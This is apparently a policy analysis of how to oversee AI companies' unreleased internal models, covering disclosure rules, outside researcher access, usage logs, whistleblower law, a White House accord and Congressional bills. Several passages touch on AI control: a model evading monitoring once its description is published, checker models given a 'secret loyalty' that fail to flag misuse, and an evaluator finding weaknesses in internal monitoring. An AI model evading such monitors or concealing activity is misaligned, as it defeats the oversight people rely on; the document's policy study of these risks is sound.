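The wording is too vague to establish a breach of the 30-day rule. The case on public deployment is stronger but still open to dispute. California can fine companies for breaking their published frameworks, but companies also write those frameworks, so similar loopholes could remain in them. An earlier discussion would have dealt mainly with what the model might do against Anthropic's wishes. Readers would have learned little from it about what Anthropic's leaders could do with the model.

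### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if a model's use changes significantly. The reports would cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Companies would publish a summary and share the sensitive details with regulators and trusted evaluators.

Several of the proposed disclosures would help detect a company that was gathering power. They include how far internal models are ahead of public ones, what share of the company's internal AI use runs on the internal models, and how many employees have access to them and how senior those employees are. If, for example, a regulator learned that the number of people with access to an internal model had fallen from 3,000 to 30 while the model's share of computing power had doubled, it would have good reason to ask what those 30 people were doing.

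Charnock and colleagues also offer a shortlist of four disclosures for companies worried about the burden. Only one of these, the difference in capabilities, bears directly on the shift of power towards AI companies. The others cover bad behaviour by models, safeguards, and human review of changes to the training process. A company that adopted only the shortlist would not have to say who could use its best model.

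Under the reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues, companies would report how many people have each level of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters. The guide organises the evidence around whether a model or insider could cause harm (means), would want to (motive) and would get the chance (opportunity). If a change seriously undermined a company's case that internal use was safe, the company would have to send a full update within 14 days.

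The guide measures risk by comparison with publicly available AI. By that standard, internal use looks most dangerous when internal models are furthest ahead of public ones, which fits the argument that unreleased models could shift power towards the companies that have them. But a company could also use the comparison to excuse a risky internal model because a rival had released something similar.

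Some companies already publish part of this information. In September, Anthropic reported that AI did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90% of its AI research (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic also proposed that companies measure how much of their AI agents' activity they monitor, how long reviews take and how much computing power goes to AI research.

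Disclosure carries risks. Rivals might put far more chips into internal research if they learned that one company was doing so. Details of a new model could reveal its maker's plans months before release, and a description of the monitoring system could help a thief, or the model itself, avoid detection. Companies can reduce these risks by delaying publication or reporting only totals, but the public then has to trust whoever sees the full report.

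Even regulators would need a way to check what companies tell them. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration only after seeing private data. Charnock and colleagues describe two other useful checks. In one, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. In the other, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluations, though, so a company with something to hide could refuse them.

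### Equal access for outside researchers

Outsiders can learn from reports what a model can do, but they still can't use it. In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo proposes giving safety researchers, auditors and similar groups access to the same models as a company's own staff. Nardo suspects this could be worth more than increasing those groups' staff tenfold. Access would also let them test a company's claims and prepare defences with tools as good as the company's own.

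Outside evaluators may be allowed to test a model without being allowed to use it for other work. According to one commenter, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. But Nardo knew of no outside evaluators who could use the best internal models to speed up their own research. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research couldn't use Claude Fable 5 without its strict filters on AI research.

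Outside groups can't easily prepare for access because the conditions keep changing. Before Mythos Preview, Nardo would have guessed that good security mattered most. Anthropic then chose partners whose software was important to the internet, and the US export controls made nationality an obstacle. Groups that depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to complain in public when it turns them down.

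Equal access for researchers would not directly benefit most people. It would check a company's power mainly by letting outsiders notice and understand what its best model made possible. For this to work, the company would need to give access to some people it expected to criticise it.

### Logs and limits on staff

A company can also restrict what its employees ask a model to do. Delaney and colleagues suggest recording internal use, looking for unusual patterns and requiring several people to approve sensitive operations. They also want companies to report whether their models refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose which internal uses they prohibit.

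Under these rules, an executive who wanted to spy on a regulator would need a model that complied and a colleague who approved the work, and would leave a record. But senior leaders may be able to change the rules or delete the record. The record would restrain them more if an outside auditor or independent directors received copies that the company couldn't alter.

People couldn't read all the logs of tens of thousands of agents, so other models would have to do most of the checking. If someone had given those models the kind of secret loyalty that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, they might fail to flag the activity that mattered most. Detailed logs would also contain trade secrets, so companies would have a legitimate reason to limit who can read them.

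### Protection for whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper note that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company.

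Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, but it need not show a report to anyone accused in it. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

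These protections would not cover every engineer who might see a model misused. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a crime. An engineer who saw executives using a model in a lawful but alarming way might still have no protection under either law. New York's act has no equivalent protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to all staff and contractors, and have it cover reports that leaders are using models to evade democratic or legal checks. This still wouldn't help if only a few loyal employees knew about the model. It would work better alongside a rule requiring companies to tell an independent body whenever they restrict a model to a small group.

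### Earlier release and its dangers

Releasing models sooner would directly narrow the capability gap. It would also let rivals and governments find out what a model can do by using it themselves.

Earlier release would also give dangerous people the model sooner, possibly before developers had patched the flaws it could find. To limit this danger, a company could release a model for ordinary work while giving only defenders access to its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public would get most of the benefit sooner, though Amazon's researchers showed that such safeguards can fail. If some abilities have to stay restricted, the company could at least announce early that they exist.

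Giving governments early access avoids some of the dangers of public release, but it can give the state the power advantage that companies would otherwise hold. The export-control episode showed that officials may be able to both examine a model and decide who uses it. Sharing information with legislators, courts and independent evaluators would make it harder for one part of government to exploit exclusive access.

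### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of oversight that companies promised to set up:

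1. Controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies before release because monitoring starts during training. But it asks companies to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways", which doesn't clearly cover an attack that executives ordered. The independent directors could be a better check on executives if they learned about the attack and had the power to stop it.

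The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the value of the audits depends heavily on whom each company hires and what it lets them see. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

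### Bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the older federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined.

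| Proposal | Status | What it could mean for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Revised, not law | Evaluations could reveal more about models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Not law | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that would not by itself stop earlier internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies could observe internal use |
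| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal) | Introduced in September 2025, not law | Officials could demand code, training data and model weights, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company |

The difference between releasing a model and using it internally matters most for the MONITOR Act, because a rule that only delays release widens the gap between the models a company can use and those available to everyone else. The FRONTIER Act's power to block dangerous models would help with internal misuse only if officials could also order a company to stop using such a model itself.

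The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have the best chance of noticing misuse, because they wouldn't have to rely on a quarterly summary. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, though that would not obviously cover harm a company intended. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, six times as long as a three-month release lag. If the evaluators reported only to the Commerce Department, their work would give that department another advantage over everyone else.
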